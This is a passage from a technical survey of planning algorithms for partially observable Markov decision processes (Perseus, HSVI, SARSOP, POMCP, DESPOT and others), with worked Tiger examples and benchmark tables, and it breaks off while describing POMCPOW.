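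*Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) collects many more beliefs, by letting a simulated agent act at random, but backs up only some of them. In each round, the planner backs up a randomly chosen belief and removes from the round's list every belief whose value the new vector improves. It then picks another belief from those left, and continues until every belief's value is at least as high as it was before the round. One vector often improves the values of many beliefs, so the number of vectors can stay small even when B is large.

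HSVI, or heuristic search value iteration, looks for the beliefs that contribute most to uncertainty about the starting belief's value. It keeps a lower bound made of α-vectors and an upper bound made of beliefs with values attached. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, describe a series of trials, each following one path down the belief tree:

1. At each belief, choose the action with the highest upper bound.
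2. Choose the observation for which Pr(z | b, a) times the excess gap at the next belief is largest. The excess gap is the distance between the two bounds minus εγ⁻ᵗ, where ε is the error allowed at the start and t is the depth.
3. Stop when the gap is no larger than εγ⁻ᵗ.
4. Back up both bounds at every belief on the path, from the deepest to the first.

The allowed gap grows with depth because discounting reduces the effect of deeper errors on the value at the initial belief. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, a gap of 2.8 is acceptable at depth 20.

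Choosing the action with the highest upper bound keeps the search from settling on a bad action. If the action is worse than its upper bound suggests, further trials lower that bound until another action has the highest one. A planner that chose the action with the highest lower bound could repeat a mediocre action forever without finding out that another was better.

In Tiger with γ = 0.95, the initial upper bound at every belief is again 200, the value of always opening the safe door, and the initial lower bound is −20, the value of always listening. At the belief 0.5, the upper bound is 189 for listening and 145 for opening either door, so the first trial begins with listening. At 0.85, listening still has the higher upper bound, 189 compared with 183.5, but at 0.97 the upper bound for opening the door that is probably safe is 196.7, which exceeds the 189 for listening. The first trial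 therefore follows the best policy, even though both bounds are still very inaccurate.

When HSVI stops, the gap at the starting belief limits how much less reward its policy can earn than the best policy. This guarantee is much more useful than the bound based on δ, because the planner computes the gap for the problem at hand. The worst-case number of backups is still exponential in the search depth.

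SARSOP tries to sample only beliefs that the agent could reach while acting optimally. In Tiger there are five of these, while arbitrary actions can produce infinitely many beliefs. But the planner doesn't know the optimal policy in advance, so it can't be sure which beliefs to sample. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee's *SARSOP* cites a proof that finding a near-optimal value remains NP-hard even when a modest number of beliefs would represent all the optimally reachable ones. Given those beliefs, a planner can find such a value in time polynomial in their number, so the hard part is finding them.

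SARSOP chooses actions and observations much as HSVI does, but it uses a different rule for when to end a path. It groups beliefs by their initial upper bound and by how spread out their probabilities are, then predicts a new belief's value from the average in its group. If the predicted value would raise the lower bound at the initial belief, the path continues past the depth where HSVI would stop. Otherwise SARSOP tries to stop early, using information from elsewhere in the tree to check whether the target gap is already within reach. It also discards beliefs it finds are not on any optimal path, which reduces the number of vectors.

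### Results on Tag and RockSample

Tag has 870 states because the robot can be in any of 29 cells, and the opponent can be in any of those cells or already caught. The robot always knows its own position but sees the opponent only when they share a cell. The opponent moves away with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays still. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for trying to tag the opponent in the right cell, and loses 10 for trying anywhere else. The discount factor is 0.95.

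This table combines results that Pineau and colleagues and Smith and Simmons report for Tag.

| Method | Average return | Planning time in seconds | Beliefs | Vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QMDP | −16.62 | 1.33 | none | 5 |
| PBVI, as first published | −9.18 | 180,880 | not reported | 1,334 |
| PBVI with greedy error reduction | −6.75 | 8,946 | 256 | 203 |
| Perseus | −6.85 | 3,076 | 10,000 | 205 |
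| HSVI | −6.37 | 10,113 | not reported | 1,657 |

The times come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable. The margin of error for the improved PBVI is 0.39 points, which is too wide to rank the best three methods by return. HSVI took 39 seconds to match the return that the original PBVI reached after two days, which Smith and Simmons count as a 4,600-fold speed-up. On the three smaller mazes they tested, HSVI was at most about three times as fast, because updating the upper bound is slow and better guidance matters less in small mazes.

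The choice of beliefs matters a great deal in Tag. When Pineau and colleagues drew beliefs at random from the whole belief space, performance did not improve even with more than 4,000 beliefs. Greedy error reduction did well with 256 beliefs, fewer than the number of states in Tag. On Hallway2, a maze with about 90 states, it needed only 32 beliefs and six seconds to match the best published return. These results are far better than the error bound can explain.

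Pineau and colleagues also tried PBVI on a more realistic version of the chase, with 676 states, in which a nursing robot searches for a patient on a map built by a real robot. The PBVI robot searched a side room, found nobody, and continued down the corridor. The QMDP robot stopped at the junction, because the patient was equally likely to be in any of three directions and QMDP assigns no value to finding out which. PBVI and Perseus reached similar final policies in similar times, but PBVI had the better policy after 100 seconds and used less memory because it stored far fewer beliefs.

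RockSample was designed to grow. In RockSample[n, k], a rover drives around an n × n grid containing k rocks, each good or bad with equal probability. Sampling a good rock earns 10 points and turns it bad, sampling a bad one loses 10, and leaving the grid on the right earns 10. The rover can also check any rock from a distance, less reliably the farther away it is. There are n² · 2ᵏ + 1 states, including one for having left. The original version of HSVI gave these results:

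| Problem | States | Return | Planning time in seconds | Vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RockSample[4, 4] | 257 | 18.0 | 577 | 458 |
| RockSample[5, 5] | 801 | 19.0 | 10,208 | 699 |
| RockSample[5, 7] | 3,201 | 23.1 | 10,263 | 287 |
| RockSample[7, 8] | 12,545 | 15.1 | 10,266 | 94 |

The policy for the largest problem was far from optimal, since the two-step lookahead that Ross and colleagues tested earned 19.45.

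A revised version, HSVI2, took about six seconds to beat the 15.1 points that HSVI had reached in nearly three hours. After allowing for a faster processor, Smith and Simmons estimated that HSVI2 was more than 300 times faster. Much of the speed-up came from exploiting the zeros in beliefs. The rover always knows its position, so in RockSample[10, 10] a belief gives positive probability to at most 1,024 of the 102,401 states. HSVI2 computes only the entries of a vector that matter at the belief it is backing up, and doesn't use the vector at beliefs that need the missing entries. It also replaces the linear programs behind the upper bound with a faster approximation. HSVI2 could plan for RockSample[10, 10], but Smith and Simmons expected it to run out of memory on a problem five to ten times larger.

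### Point-based planning in 2025 and 2026

Point-based solvers are still useful as a reference for methods that scale further but offer no guarantee. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) uses SARSOP this way on a system of four deteriorating components that works if at least k of them work. Each component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at every step the planner can leave it alone, inspect it or repair it. Inspections are sometimes wrong. The aim is to minimise the total discounted cost of inspections, repairs and system failures.

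The system has only 3⁴ = 81 states, but it was the largest one for which SARSOP could provide a baseline. For every value of k, the solver reached its 48-hour limit before its bounds met.

| Components that must work | Approximate lower bound on the optimal cost | Cost of SARSOP's policy | Largest possible saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 4 | 43.67 | 50.41 | 13% |
| 2 of 4 | 113.19 | 138.59 | 18% |
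| 3 of 4 | 272.84 | 303.93 | 10% |
| 4 of 4 | 727.36 | 747.54 | 3% |

Bhustali and colleagues call these policies near-optimal. The bounds alone don't establish this, but the test results are better evidence. None of the nine learning algorithms they tested beat SARSOP by more than sampling error, and when only one component had to work, an optimised rule of thumb cost 39% more than SARSOP's policy.

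Researchers measured how much is lost when a separate learning agent controls each component. Compared with SARSOP, the average loss was 0.3% when all four components had to work and 10.3% when one was enough. If the true optimum were as low as the bounds allow, these losses would be about 3% and 27%. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the main finding that spare components make coordination harder holds either way.

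The time a backup takes depends on |A||Z| as well as on the number of states, which helps explain why SARSOP failed on the 81-state maintenance problem in 2026 although HSVI2 had handled over 100,000 states before 2008. The product |A||Z| is 30 for RockSample[10, 10], which has 15 actions and 2 observations, but 6,561 for the maintenance problem, which has 81 joint actions and 81 joint observations. A fifth component would raise the numbers of states, actions and observations to 243 each, and projecting one vector with dense transitions would take 81 times as long.

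Large numbers of states also remain a barrier. In the 2025 tests by You and colleagues, the leading offline method could not handle the seven million states of RockSample with 15 rocks.

### Where selecting beliefs stops helping

Choosing beliefs limits how many α-vectors the planner keeps but doesn't shorten them. Each vector has |S| entries, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With seven million states, one full vector takes about 59 megabytes, and a thousand take about 59 gigabytes. Storing only the relevant entries helps when part of the state is visible, as the rover's position is, but the number of entries needed for the hidden part still grows exponentially. With 15 rocks, a single belief covers up to 32,768 states, and each extra rock doubles this limit.

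A backup must also choose a vector for every possible observation, including very unlikely ones. The time this takes is only proportional to the number of observations, |Z|, but |Z| can be enormous. FieldVisionRockSample with 20 rocks would have over a million possible observations. If a sensor's readings were continuous, the planner could never go through them all.

Longer horizons weaken the error guarantees and deepen the search. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the δ-based error bound by 25. With ε = 1, it also lengthens HSVI's first trial in Tiger from 106 steps to about 700.

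Without discounting, the upper bound may never improve. Suppose the agent wants to maximise its chance of eventually reaching a goal, and the upper bound on this chance is 1 at some belief. If waiting leaves the belief unchanged, a backup gives waiting a value of 1, even if the real chance is small. With γ = 0.95, repeated backups would lower the value of waiting to 0.95, then to about 0.90, and the error would keep shrinking. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) describes the same failure when the values of several beliefs depend on one another. Its remedy is to interrupt the trials from time to time and recompute the upper bounds over the whole graph of beliefs explored so far.

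## Searching a sampled part of the belief tree

An online planner needs a value only for the current belief, so it can do without α-vectors. But the belief tree it searches still has (|A||Z|)^D beliefs at depth D. The planner can use bounds to rule out branches that cannot change the decision, or sample branches at random and estimate values from them. The best planners do both.

### Cutting branches with value bounds

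Branch-and-bound search keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every belief in the tree. At the leaves, the bounds come from rough offline solutions. The lower bound might be the value of repeating one action forever, and the upper bound might come from QMDP. The planner then uses the Bellman equation to compute bounds for the beliefs above, up to the root. If one action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound, the first action cannot be the best, so the planner drops everything beneath it.

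The bounds have to be fairly tight for this to work. In Tiger with γ = 0.95, always listening is worth −20, so listening is worth at least −20. Opening a door at the belief 0.5 loses 45 points on average and returns the belief to 0.5, so its upper bound is −45 + 0.95U, where U is the upper bound on that belief's value. The planner can discard opening only if this is below −20, which means U must be below about 26. The simplest upper bound is 200, and the true value is about 19.

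RTBSS, the nearly exhaustive search described earlier, applies this rule down to a fixed depth. It examines actions in descending order of their upper bounds, so once it can discard one action, it can discard all the remaining ones.

Heuristic search has no fixed depth. It expands one leaf at a time and chooses the leaf that seems to contribute most to the uncertainty at the root. Ross and colleagues compared several rules for choosing it. The best overall, AEMS2, considers only leaves that the agent would reach by always taking the action with the highest upper bound. It gives each of these leaves the score

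γᵈ × (probability of the observations on the path) × (upper bound − lower bound),

where d is the leaf's depth. Of two leaves at the same depth, one with probability 0.9 and a gap of 10 therefore comes before one with probability 0.1 and a gap of 50.

Restricting the search to promising actions matters. A rule from 1973 uses a similar score but considers every action that the bounds have not yet eliminated. In RockSample, each of the rover's moves has only one possible outcome, while checking a rock gives either reading with probability 0.5. Under this rule, paths made only of moves therefore scored highest, and the search never looked at what would follow a check. The rover drove straight to the exit and earned 7.35, the same as it would have earned without any search.

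The next table compares RTBSS with AEMS2, using the same bounds. AEMS2 had one second per action, and RTBSS searched to the depths given earlier, which took up to three seconds.

| Problem | Observations | Return with RTBSS | Return with AEMS2 | Reduction in the gap at the root with AEMS2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag | 30 | −10.31 | −6.19 | 76% |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 2 | 10.30 | 20.75 | 52% |
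| FieldVisionRockSample, 5 rocks | 32 | 16.54 | 21.18 | 32% |
| FieldVisionRockSample, 7 rocks | 128 | 20.57 | 23.39 | 13% |

AEMS2 earned more reward on every problem, but it reduced the gap much less on problems with many observations. It still reduced the gap well on Tag, which has many observations, because only two of them are possible on most steps.

The reason is that expanding a leaf still creates a new belief for every action and every possible observation. With 7 rocks, one expansion can create 5 × 128 = 640 beliefs. AEMS2's tree contained about 4,070 beliefs on average, so the planner made fewer than ten expansions in a second of computing. It uses the score to choose which of the new beliefs to pursue, but only after it has computed all of them. With 20 rocks, a single expansion would create over five million beliefs.

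### Sampling the outcomes of each action

Sparse sampling estimates the value of each action from randomly sampled outcomes instead of listing them all. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) introduced it for problems in which the agent sees the state. It needs only a generative model, a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. At each node, the planner simulates every action C times and estimates the value of each resulting state in the same way, down to depth D. It then averages each action's C samples and takes the action with the highest average.

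The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states. A poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Similarly, the error of an average over C sampled outcomes depends on C and on the range of the values, so a sample can include only a tiny fraction of the possible next states and still give a good estimate of their average value.

A planner can search a POMDP's belief tree by sampling C observations for each action instead of considering all of them. *Approximate Planning for Factored POMDPs using Belief State Simplification* (McAllester and Singh, 1999) takes this approach and uses Boyen and Koller's clusters to keep the beliefs small. With |A| actions, level D of the sampled tree has at most (|A|C)^D beliefs. For 5 actions, 100 observations and a depth of 5, the full tree has about 3 × 10¹³ beliefs at the last level, while sampling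 10 observations per action leaves about 300 million. That is 100,000 times fewer, but the number still grows exponentially with depth.

The theorem behind sparse sampling requires far more than 10 samples. For three actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.95 and an error of 1 point when values can reach 20, its formulas give a depth of about 200 and a C of about 10¹³. No computer could build such a tree. Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. This reduces the running time to roughly its square root, which is still far too long.

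According to Ross and colleagues, the method usually earns good returns with far fewer samples than the theory requires. But it cannot safely discard actions, because a bound averaged over a sample may be wrong.

### How POMCP works

POMCP, short for partially observable Monte Carlo planning, spends its simulations unevenly. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, adapted it from tree-search methods that had done well in the game of Go. Each node of its tree is a history, and the current belief is a set of particles. One simulation works as follows:

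1. Draw a state at random from the particles.
2. At each history h in the tree, choose the action a with the highest value of V(ha) + c√(ln N(h) / N(ha)). Here V(ha) is the average return of earlier simulations that took a after h, N(h) is the number of simulations that have passed through h, and N(ha) is the number of those that took a.
3. Give the state and the action to the simulator, which returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Move to the history that includes this action and observation.
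4. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add it. From there, choose actions at random until discounting makes further rewards negligible.
5. Go back up the path and update the count and the average return at every step.

The formula in the second step is an upper confidence rule. Its second term gives a larger bonus to actions the search has rarely tried, and c scales that bonus. Suppose that after 100 simulations of Tiger from the belief 0.5, the planner has listened first in 80, with an average return of 5. It has opened the left door first in 10, with an average of −40, and the right door first in 10, with an average of −45. With c = 110, listening scores 31.4, the left door 34.6 and the right door 29.6. The next simulation therefore opens the left door first, despite its poor average, in case the first ten tries were unlucky. As the counts grow, the bonuses shrink and most simulations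 listen first.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return and receives a real observation. The node for that action and observation becomes the new root, and the planner deletes everything outside its subtree. Each node stores the simulated states that passed through it, and those at the new root become the particles for the new belief. If there are too few, the planner can draw particles from the previous belief, simulate the real action from each, and keep the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one.

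Because the planner samples states, it never sums over S or updates a belief inside the tree. A simulated step therefore takes as long as one call to the simulator, whether there are ten states or 10⁵⁶. Sampling histories limits the size of the tree, since each simulation adds one node. 100,000 simulations produce at most 100,000 nodes, even if the full tree has 10³⁰. The upper confidence rule also concentrates the simulations on promising actions, whereas sparse sampling samples every action equally.

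Silver and Veness prove that if the search starts from the correct belief, the estimated values converge to the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows. The proof treats each history as a state in a fully observed process. Drawing a state from the belief and simulating forward from it produces histories with the same probabilities as in that process, so an existing convergence theorem applies. The theorem gives no useful limit on how many simulations a particular problem needs.

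### Battleship and PocMan

Silver and Veness tested POMCP on two games that were far too large for planners that update exact beliefs. In one of them, Battleship, ships lie hidden on a 10 × 10 grid, and the agent fires at one cell at a time and learns only whether it hit. The game has about 10¹⁸ states, so an exact belief would take about eight billion gigabytes to store. The agent loses 1 point per shot and earns 100 for sinking the last ship, so its total score is the number of cells it did not have to fire at.

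In PocMan, a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, the agent moves through a maze, eating food and avoiding four ghosts. After each move it receives only ten yes-or-no signals: whether it sees a ghost in each of four directions, whether it hears one nearby, whether there is a wall on each side, and whether it smells food. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible observations. The agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for dying, and gains 10 for eating food and 25 for eating a ghost.

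The comparison method, simple rollouts, builds no tree. It tries each action many times in simulation, chooses later actions at random, and picks the action with the best average result. In some runs, both methods had domain knowledge in the form of preferred actions, such as not moving towards a visible ghost. The number of simulations per move ranged from about 10 to 100,000 in both games.

In Battleship, POMCP sank all the ships on average more than 50 moves sooner than random firing, and more than 25 moves sooner than random firing that avoided cells the rules exclude. Most of this gain came from the rollouts, since searching with a tree was only slightly better than using simple rollouts alone. Deeper search helps little here because the differences between shots are small and the returns vary a great deal.

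The tree made a larger difference in the other problems. The table also includes RockSample, where POMCP had one second per action and used preferred actions. The PocMan scores are undiscounted and the RockSample scores are discounted.

| Problem | States | POMCP | Simple rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocMan, no domain knowledge | about 10⁵⁶ | 260 | 130 |
| PocMan, preferred actions | about 10⁵⁶ | over 300 | 230 |
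| RockSample, 8 rocks | 12,544 | 20.71 | 9.46 |
| RockSample, 11 rocks | 247,808 | 20.01 | 8.70 |
| RockSample, 15 rocks | 7,372,800 | 15.32 | 7.56 |

With 8 rocks, the best planners that used exact beliefs earned about 21.4, slightly more than POMCP. With 11 rocks, SARSOP earned 21.56 after about 1,000 seconds of offline planning, and POMCP matched it when it had four seconds per action. None of the planners that used exact beliefs could run with 15 rocks.

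These results show that a huge number of states need not prevent planning. They are weaker evidence of how close POMCP comes to the best policy in the largest problems, where it was compared only with a search without a tree and nobody could compute the optimal score for PocMan.

The trees were probably also shallow in places. PocMan has 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 combinations of action and observation per step. If all were equally likely, 100,000 simulations would visit each history of length one about 24 times and would miss most histories of length two. Walls and food make many combinations impossible or rare, so the real tree goes deeper, but much of POMCP's estimate of later rewards still comes from random play below the tree.

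### DESPOT and its fixed scenarios

DESPOT, short for determinized sparse partially observable tree, draws all its random numbers before it searches. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) defines a scenario as a starting state drawn from the current belief, followed by a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. At each step, a deterministic version of the simulator uses the next number on the list to determine what happens. In Tiger, for example, the growl might come from the correct side whenever the number is below 0.85. If the tiger is on the left and the numbers are 0.30, 0.91 and 0.12, an agent that listens three times hears left, right, left.

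Within a scenario, a sequence of actions has only one outcome. The planner draws K scenarios and builds a tree containing every action but only the observations that occur in at least one of them. There are |A|^D action sequences of length D, and each scenario follows one path for each sequence, so level D has at most |A|^D K nodes. For 5 actions, 100 observations and a depth of 5, the numbers of beliefs at the last level are:

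| Method | Formula | Beliefs at depth 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full belief tree | (\|A\|\|Z\|)^D | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Sparse sampling with C = 10 | (\|A\|C)^D | 312,500,000 |
| DESPOT with K = 500 | \|A\|^D K | 1,562,500 |

DESPOT's formula no longer includes the number of observations, but the number of actions is still raised to a power. With 5 actions and a depth of 90, the limit would still be above 10⁶⁵.

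DESPOT therefore builds only part of the tree. It follows one path at a time, guided by upper and lower bounds much as HSVI is. Each exploration adds at most about D + K nodes, so a thousand explorations with D = 90 and K = 500 add at most about 590,000. The planner can stop at any time and use the best action found so far.

All the scenarios share one tree, so the planner must choose the same action for all scenarios that have produced the same history. An earlier method, hindsight optimization, plans for each scenario separately and averages the results. In Tiger, each plan would be made with the tiger's location already known, so there would be no reason to listen. QMDP has the same flaw. Ye and colleagues point out that the averaged value is only an upper bound on what the agent can achieve.

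### Overfitting and the size of a plan

A plan that does well in K scenarios may do badly in others. With only two scenarios in Tiger, there is an even chance that both have the tiger on the same side. Opening the other door immediately would then carry no risk in either scenario. Using 500 scenarios prevents this at the root, but far down the tree only one scenario may be consistent with a history. The plan from there would be chosen as if the state and every future growl were known.

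DESPOT discourages such plans by penalising their size (regularisation). It maximises the average return over the scenarios minus λ|π|, where λ is a constant and |π| is the number of histories at which the plan specifies an action of its own. At all other histories, including those with an observation that none of the scenarios contained, the agent follows a simple default policy supplied by the designer.

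Suppose K = 500, λ = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, and the planner has found a way to gain 100 points over the default policy after a history of four steps. If only one scenario reaches this history, the gain adds (1/500) × 0.95⁴ × 100 ≈ 0.16 to the average return. This is less than the penalty of 0.2 for one extra node, so the planner keeps the default. If 50 scenarios reach it, the gain adds about 8.1, which justifies up to 40 extra nodes.

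Kearns, Mansour and Ng had earlier used the same random sample to judge many policies in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*. They build trees in which each history has one simulated outcome for every action. Any policy follows a single path through such a tree, so a planner can evaluate all its policies on the same trees. The number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so a million policies require about twice as many trees as a thousand. Testing each policy on its own simulations would require a thousand times as many simulations for the same increase.

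Ye and colleagues prove a guarantee of a similar kind. Let π be any policy, let V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) be the highest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and choose a constant α between 0 and 1. If λ has the value that the theorem prescribes, then with probability at least 1 − p the plan found by a complete search of the DESPOT is worth at least

((1 − α)/(1 + α)) V_π − (V_max/(1 + α)) E,

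where the error term is

E = [ln(8/p) + |π| ln(KD|A||Z|)] / (αK) + (1 − α) [√(2 ln(2/p)/K) + γ^D].

The first part of E covers the risk of overfitting, which grows with the size of π and shrinks as K increases. The second part covers the random error in estimating the value of π and the rewards beyond depth D. The number of observations appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 100 observations to a million has a modest effect. If some small policy is nearly optimal, it is enough to sample a number of scenarios roughly proportional to its size.

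In a problem with 5 actions, 100 observations, γ = 0.95, a depth of 90 and p = 0.05, the theorem can be used to compare DESPOT's plan with a policy of 10 nodes. For K = 100,000 and α = 0.1, it guarantees that the plan is worth at least 82% of that policy's value, minus 3.6% of V_max. For K = 500, no choice of α makes the bound positive, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

Good policies can also be much larger. One that responds differently to each of 100 observations for three steps has 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 nodes. Ye and colleagues accept that the number of scenarios needed may be exponential in the worst case, but argue that such cases may be uncommon. They report good results with only 500 scenarios on some large problems, and DESPOT handled problems with up to 10⁵⁶ states. It also steered a golf cart among pedestrians in real time and was a core part of the mine-detection system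 that won a robotics competition in 2015. The theorem gives no guarantee at K = 500, so the case for using so few scenarios is empirical.

A computer can also simulate fixed scenarios in parallel, as HyP-DESPOT does partly on a graphics processor. A 20-fold speed-up, such as VOPP achieved over HyP-DESPOT, would let a planner add fewer than two levels to a complete DESPOT with 5 actions in the same time.

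### When the sample misleads the search

Silver and Veness write that sampling breaks the curse of dimensionality and the curse of history. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (Zhou, Gao and Yu, 2026), which builds a planner for long-running tasks on top of POMCP, says only that sampling mitigates them. "Mitigates" is more accurate, because in the worst case sampling can take longer than a full search.

Ye and colleagues cite an analysis by Coquelin and Munos (2007) showing that upper-confidence tree search can need exp(exp(…exp(1)…)) steps, a tower of exponentials. This happens because of how the upper confidence rule chooses actions. If an action's average return is lower than the best action's by Δ, the rule tries it for the nth time only when c√(ln N/n) reaches about Δ, which takes N ≈ exp(nΔ²/c²) visits to the parent node. Suppose a large reward lies at the end of a chain of actions, each of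 which at first looks worse than an alternative by Δ = c. Trying the last action 3 times takes about e³ ≈ 20 visits to the node where it is chosen. Those 20 visits require about e²⁰ ≈ 485 million visits to the node one step earlier, which in turn require about e to the power of 485 million visits to the node before that. With two actions per step and no uncertainty, a full search of a four-step chain would examine 2⁴ = 16 paths.

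Other ways of choosing actions avoid the tower but can still take exponential time. Kearns and colleagues prove that any planner with only a simulator needs on the order of 2^H simulator calls in some problems, where H is the number of steps that matter for the required accuracy. Their example has two actions at each step and a reward at just one of the 2^H endpoints. A simulation reveals where the reward is only if it reaches that endpoint. With 30 steps, there are about a billion endpoints. The agent always sees the state, so the difficulty comes from the horizon, not from uncertainty about the state.

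Most real problems offer more guidance. A robot that needs to reach a charging station can usually tell whether it is getting closer, and a designer can supply a default policy or preferred actions that lead towards it. POMCP's results in PocMan with and without preferred actions suggest how much such guidance can improve performance.

Rare observations cause a different kind of error. Ross and colleagues argue that a few samples are often enough because the most likely observations usually have the greatest effect on an action's value and are also the most likely to be sampled. This fails when an unlikely observation has very serious consequences. Suppose a drone can save 5 points by taking a short route, but with probability 0.001 it receives a signal-loss warning there, and then crashes and loses 10,000 points. The expected loss from crashing is 10 points, so the drone should take the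 longer route. With 500 scenarios, however, there is a 61% chance that none contains the warning (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), and the short route then looks safe.

More simulations would fix this case, because 100,000 POMCP simulations of the short route would include about 100 crashes. But if a crash required two independent events of this kind, it would occur about once in a million simulations, and 100,000 would usually include none. A larger penalty would make the decision more important, but it wouldn't make a crash any more likely to appear in the simulations.

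### Running out of particles

POMCP's convergence theorem assumes a correct belief, but the particles that represent the belief can run out, as in any particle filter. In Battleship the ships never move, so an arrangement lost from the particle set cannot return. If each shot's result rules out half of the remaining arrangements, 1,000 different arrangements shrink to about one after ten shots, and the agent then acts as if it knew where the ships were.

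Refilling the set can also be slow when the real observation was unlikely. If its probability was 1/1,024, the planner has to simulate about a million steps to find 1,000 matching states.

Silver and Veness repaired their particle sets by adding altered copies of existing particles. In Battleship, they swapped two ships of different sizes, replaced one large ship with two smaller ones, or moved up to four ships to new places, and kept the new arrangement if it was legal. In PocMan, they moved one or two ghosts to random places and kept the result if it fitted the latest observation. When the search used n simulations, they added n/16 such particles after each move.

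"Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs" describes adding altered particles as particularly important in Battleship. This step weakens one of POMCP's main attractions, that it needs only a simulator, because the designer must also know which changes to a state are plausible, and these differ for every problem. The altered particles also may not occur in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, so the repaired set avoids collapse but its probabilities may still be wrong.

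### Bounds that hold with certainty

POMCP's guarantee applies only in the limit of infinitely many simulations, and DESPOT's holds only with high probability. *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2025) derives bounds that a planner can compute at any time and that hold with certainty, even if the tree contains only some of the observations.

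Their method adds up the probability of everything the tree leaves out. Suppose first that the planner computes exact beliefs but follows only some observations. For each future step, it calculates the total probability of the histories in the tree under a given policy. The remaining probability belongs to histories it has ignored, and the reward at that step cannot exceed R_max in size. The policy's true value therefore differs from the value computed in the tree by at most

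R_max × Σ (1 − probability covered at that step),

where the sum runs over the remaining steps. If the tree covers 90% of the probability after one step, 81% after two and 73% after three, the error is at most (0.10 + 0.19 + 0.27) R_max = 0.56 R_max. Adding this error to the computed value gives an upper bound, and choosing the best upper bound at every belief gives one for the optimal policy as well.

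In the drone example, these bounds would account for the missing warning. If the tree covered everything except the warning, 0.1% of the probability would be missing at every later step. With R_max = 10,000 and ten steps to go, the value of the short route would be uncertain by up to 100 points, far more than the 5 points it saves, so the bounds would not yet show that the short route is better. If the planner used the upper bounds to choose where to search next, it would eventually add the warning to the tree.

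Computing exact beliefs takes too much computation in most large problems, so Barenboim and Indelman extend the method to trees that also leave out some of the states. They prove that a search guided by the bounds finds the optimal solution in finite time. They also add the bounds to POMCP and DESPOT, and their experiments on finite-horizon problems show that choosing actions by the bounds can improve on the original planners with little extra computation.

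However, the planner needs the actual probabilities of starting states, transitions and observations, which a simulator that only produces samples does not provide. The bounds also widen quickly as the horizon grows. A tree that covers 99% of the probability at each step covers only about 40% after 90 steps, and the error bound for the later steps is then not much tighter than one that assumes nothing about them.

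## Large and continuous observation spaces

POMCP and DESPOT sample observations instead of listing every possible one, and give each distinct observation its own branch. This works as long as the simulations keep producing the same observations. A range finder that returns a real number almost never gives the same reading twice, so almost every simulation starts a new branch instead of returning to an old one. A sensor with millions of discrete readings has nearly the same effect.

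### One particle per branch

*Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces* (Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg, 2019) uses a modified version of Tiger to illustrate the problem. Opening a door ends the game and earns +10 or −10. Listening loses 2 points and waiting loses 1. After either action, the agent receives a number between 0 and 1. This number is uniformly random and carries no information if the agent waited, but if it listened, there is an 85% chance that the number falls in the half of the range that matches the tiger's side. The game lasts at most three steps, and γ is 0.95.

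From a belief of 0.5, the best plan is to listen once and open the door on the side opposite the sound. Opening that door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7, so the plan is worth −2 + 0.95 × 7 = 4.65. Waiting first only delays this plan and lowers its value to −1 + 0.95 × 4.65 = 3.42.

Suppose a planner samples observations for each action and searches below each one, using unweighted particles. In one simulation the tiger is on the left, the agent waits, and the observation is 0.3172. The planner creates a branch for 0.3172 and puts the simulated state in it. No other simulation produces this number, so the branch contains a single particle and the tiger's position looks certain. Opening the right door then looks worth 10. The same happens in every other branch, so waiting appears to be worth −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 and listening −2 + 0.95 × 10 = 7.5.

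The agent waits. Its belief is still 0.5, so if it plans the same way again, it will wait again. More simulations don't help because they only add more branches with one particle each. The values 8.5 and 7.5 are the same as those of QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after one step.

### Progressive widening

Continuous observations also keep POMCP's tree from growing past the first layer of observations, because each simulation adds a new node there and then switches to random play. Progressive widening makes the tree deeper by limiting a node that simulations have visited N times to about kN^α children, where k and α are constants chosen by the designer. Once a node has reached its limit, the planner sends further simulations to existing children. With k = 5 and α = 1/15, an action has about 8 observation branches after 1,000 visits and 11 after 100,000, so each branch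 receives enough visits for the search to continue below it. Double progressive widening applies a similar limit to actions, which allows them to be continuous too.

Widening does not fix the one-particle branches, because a simulation sent to an existing branch continues from the only state stored there. In *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) proved that a slightly modified POMCP with double progressive widening converges to the QMDP values when observations are continuous. They point out that DESPOT has the same weakness, since two of its scenarios share a branch only if they produced exactly the same observation.

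### How POMCPOW weights its particles

Sunberg and Kochenderfer's remedy, POMCPOW, lets a branch contain states that did not produce its observation. At each step of a simulation it does the following:

1. Choose an action with the upper confidence rule and simulate it, which gives a next state, an observation and a reward.
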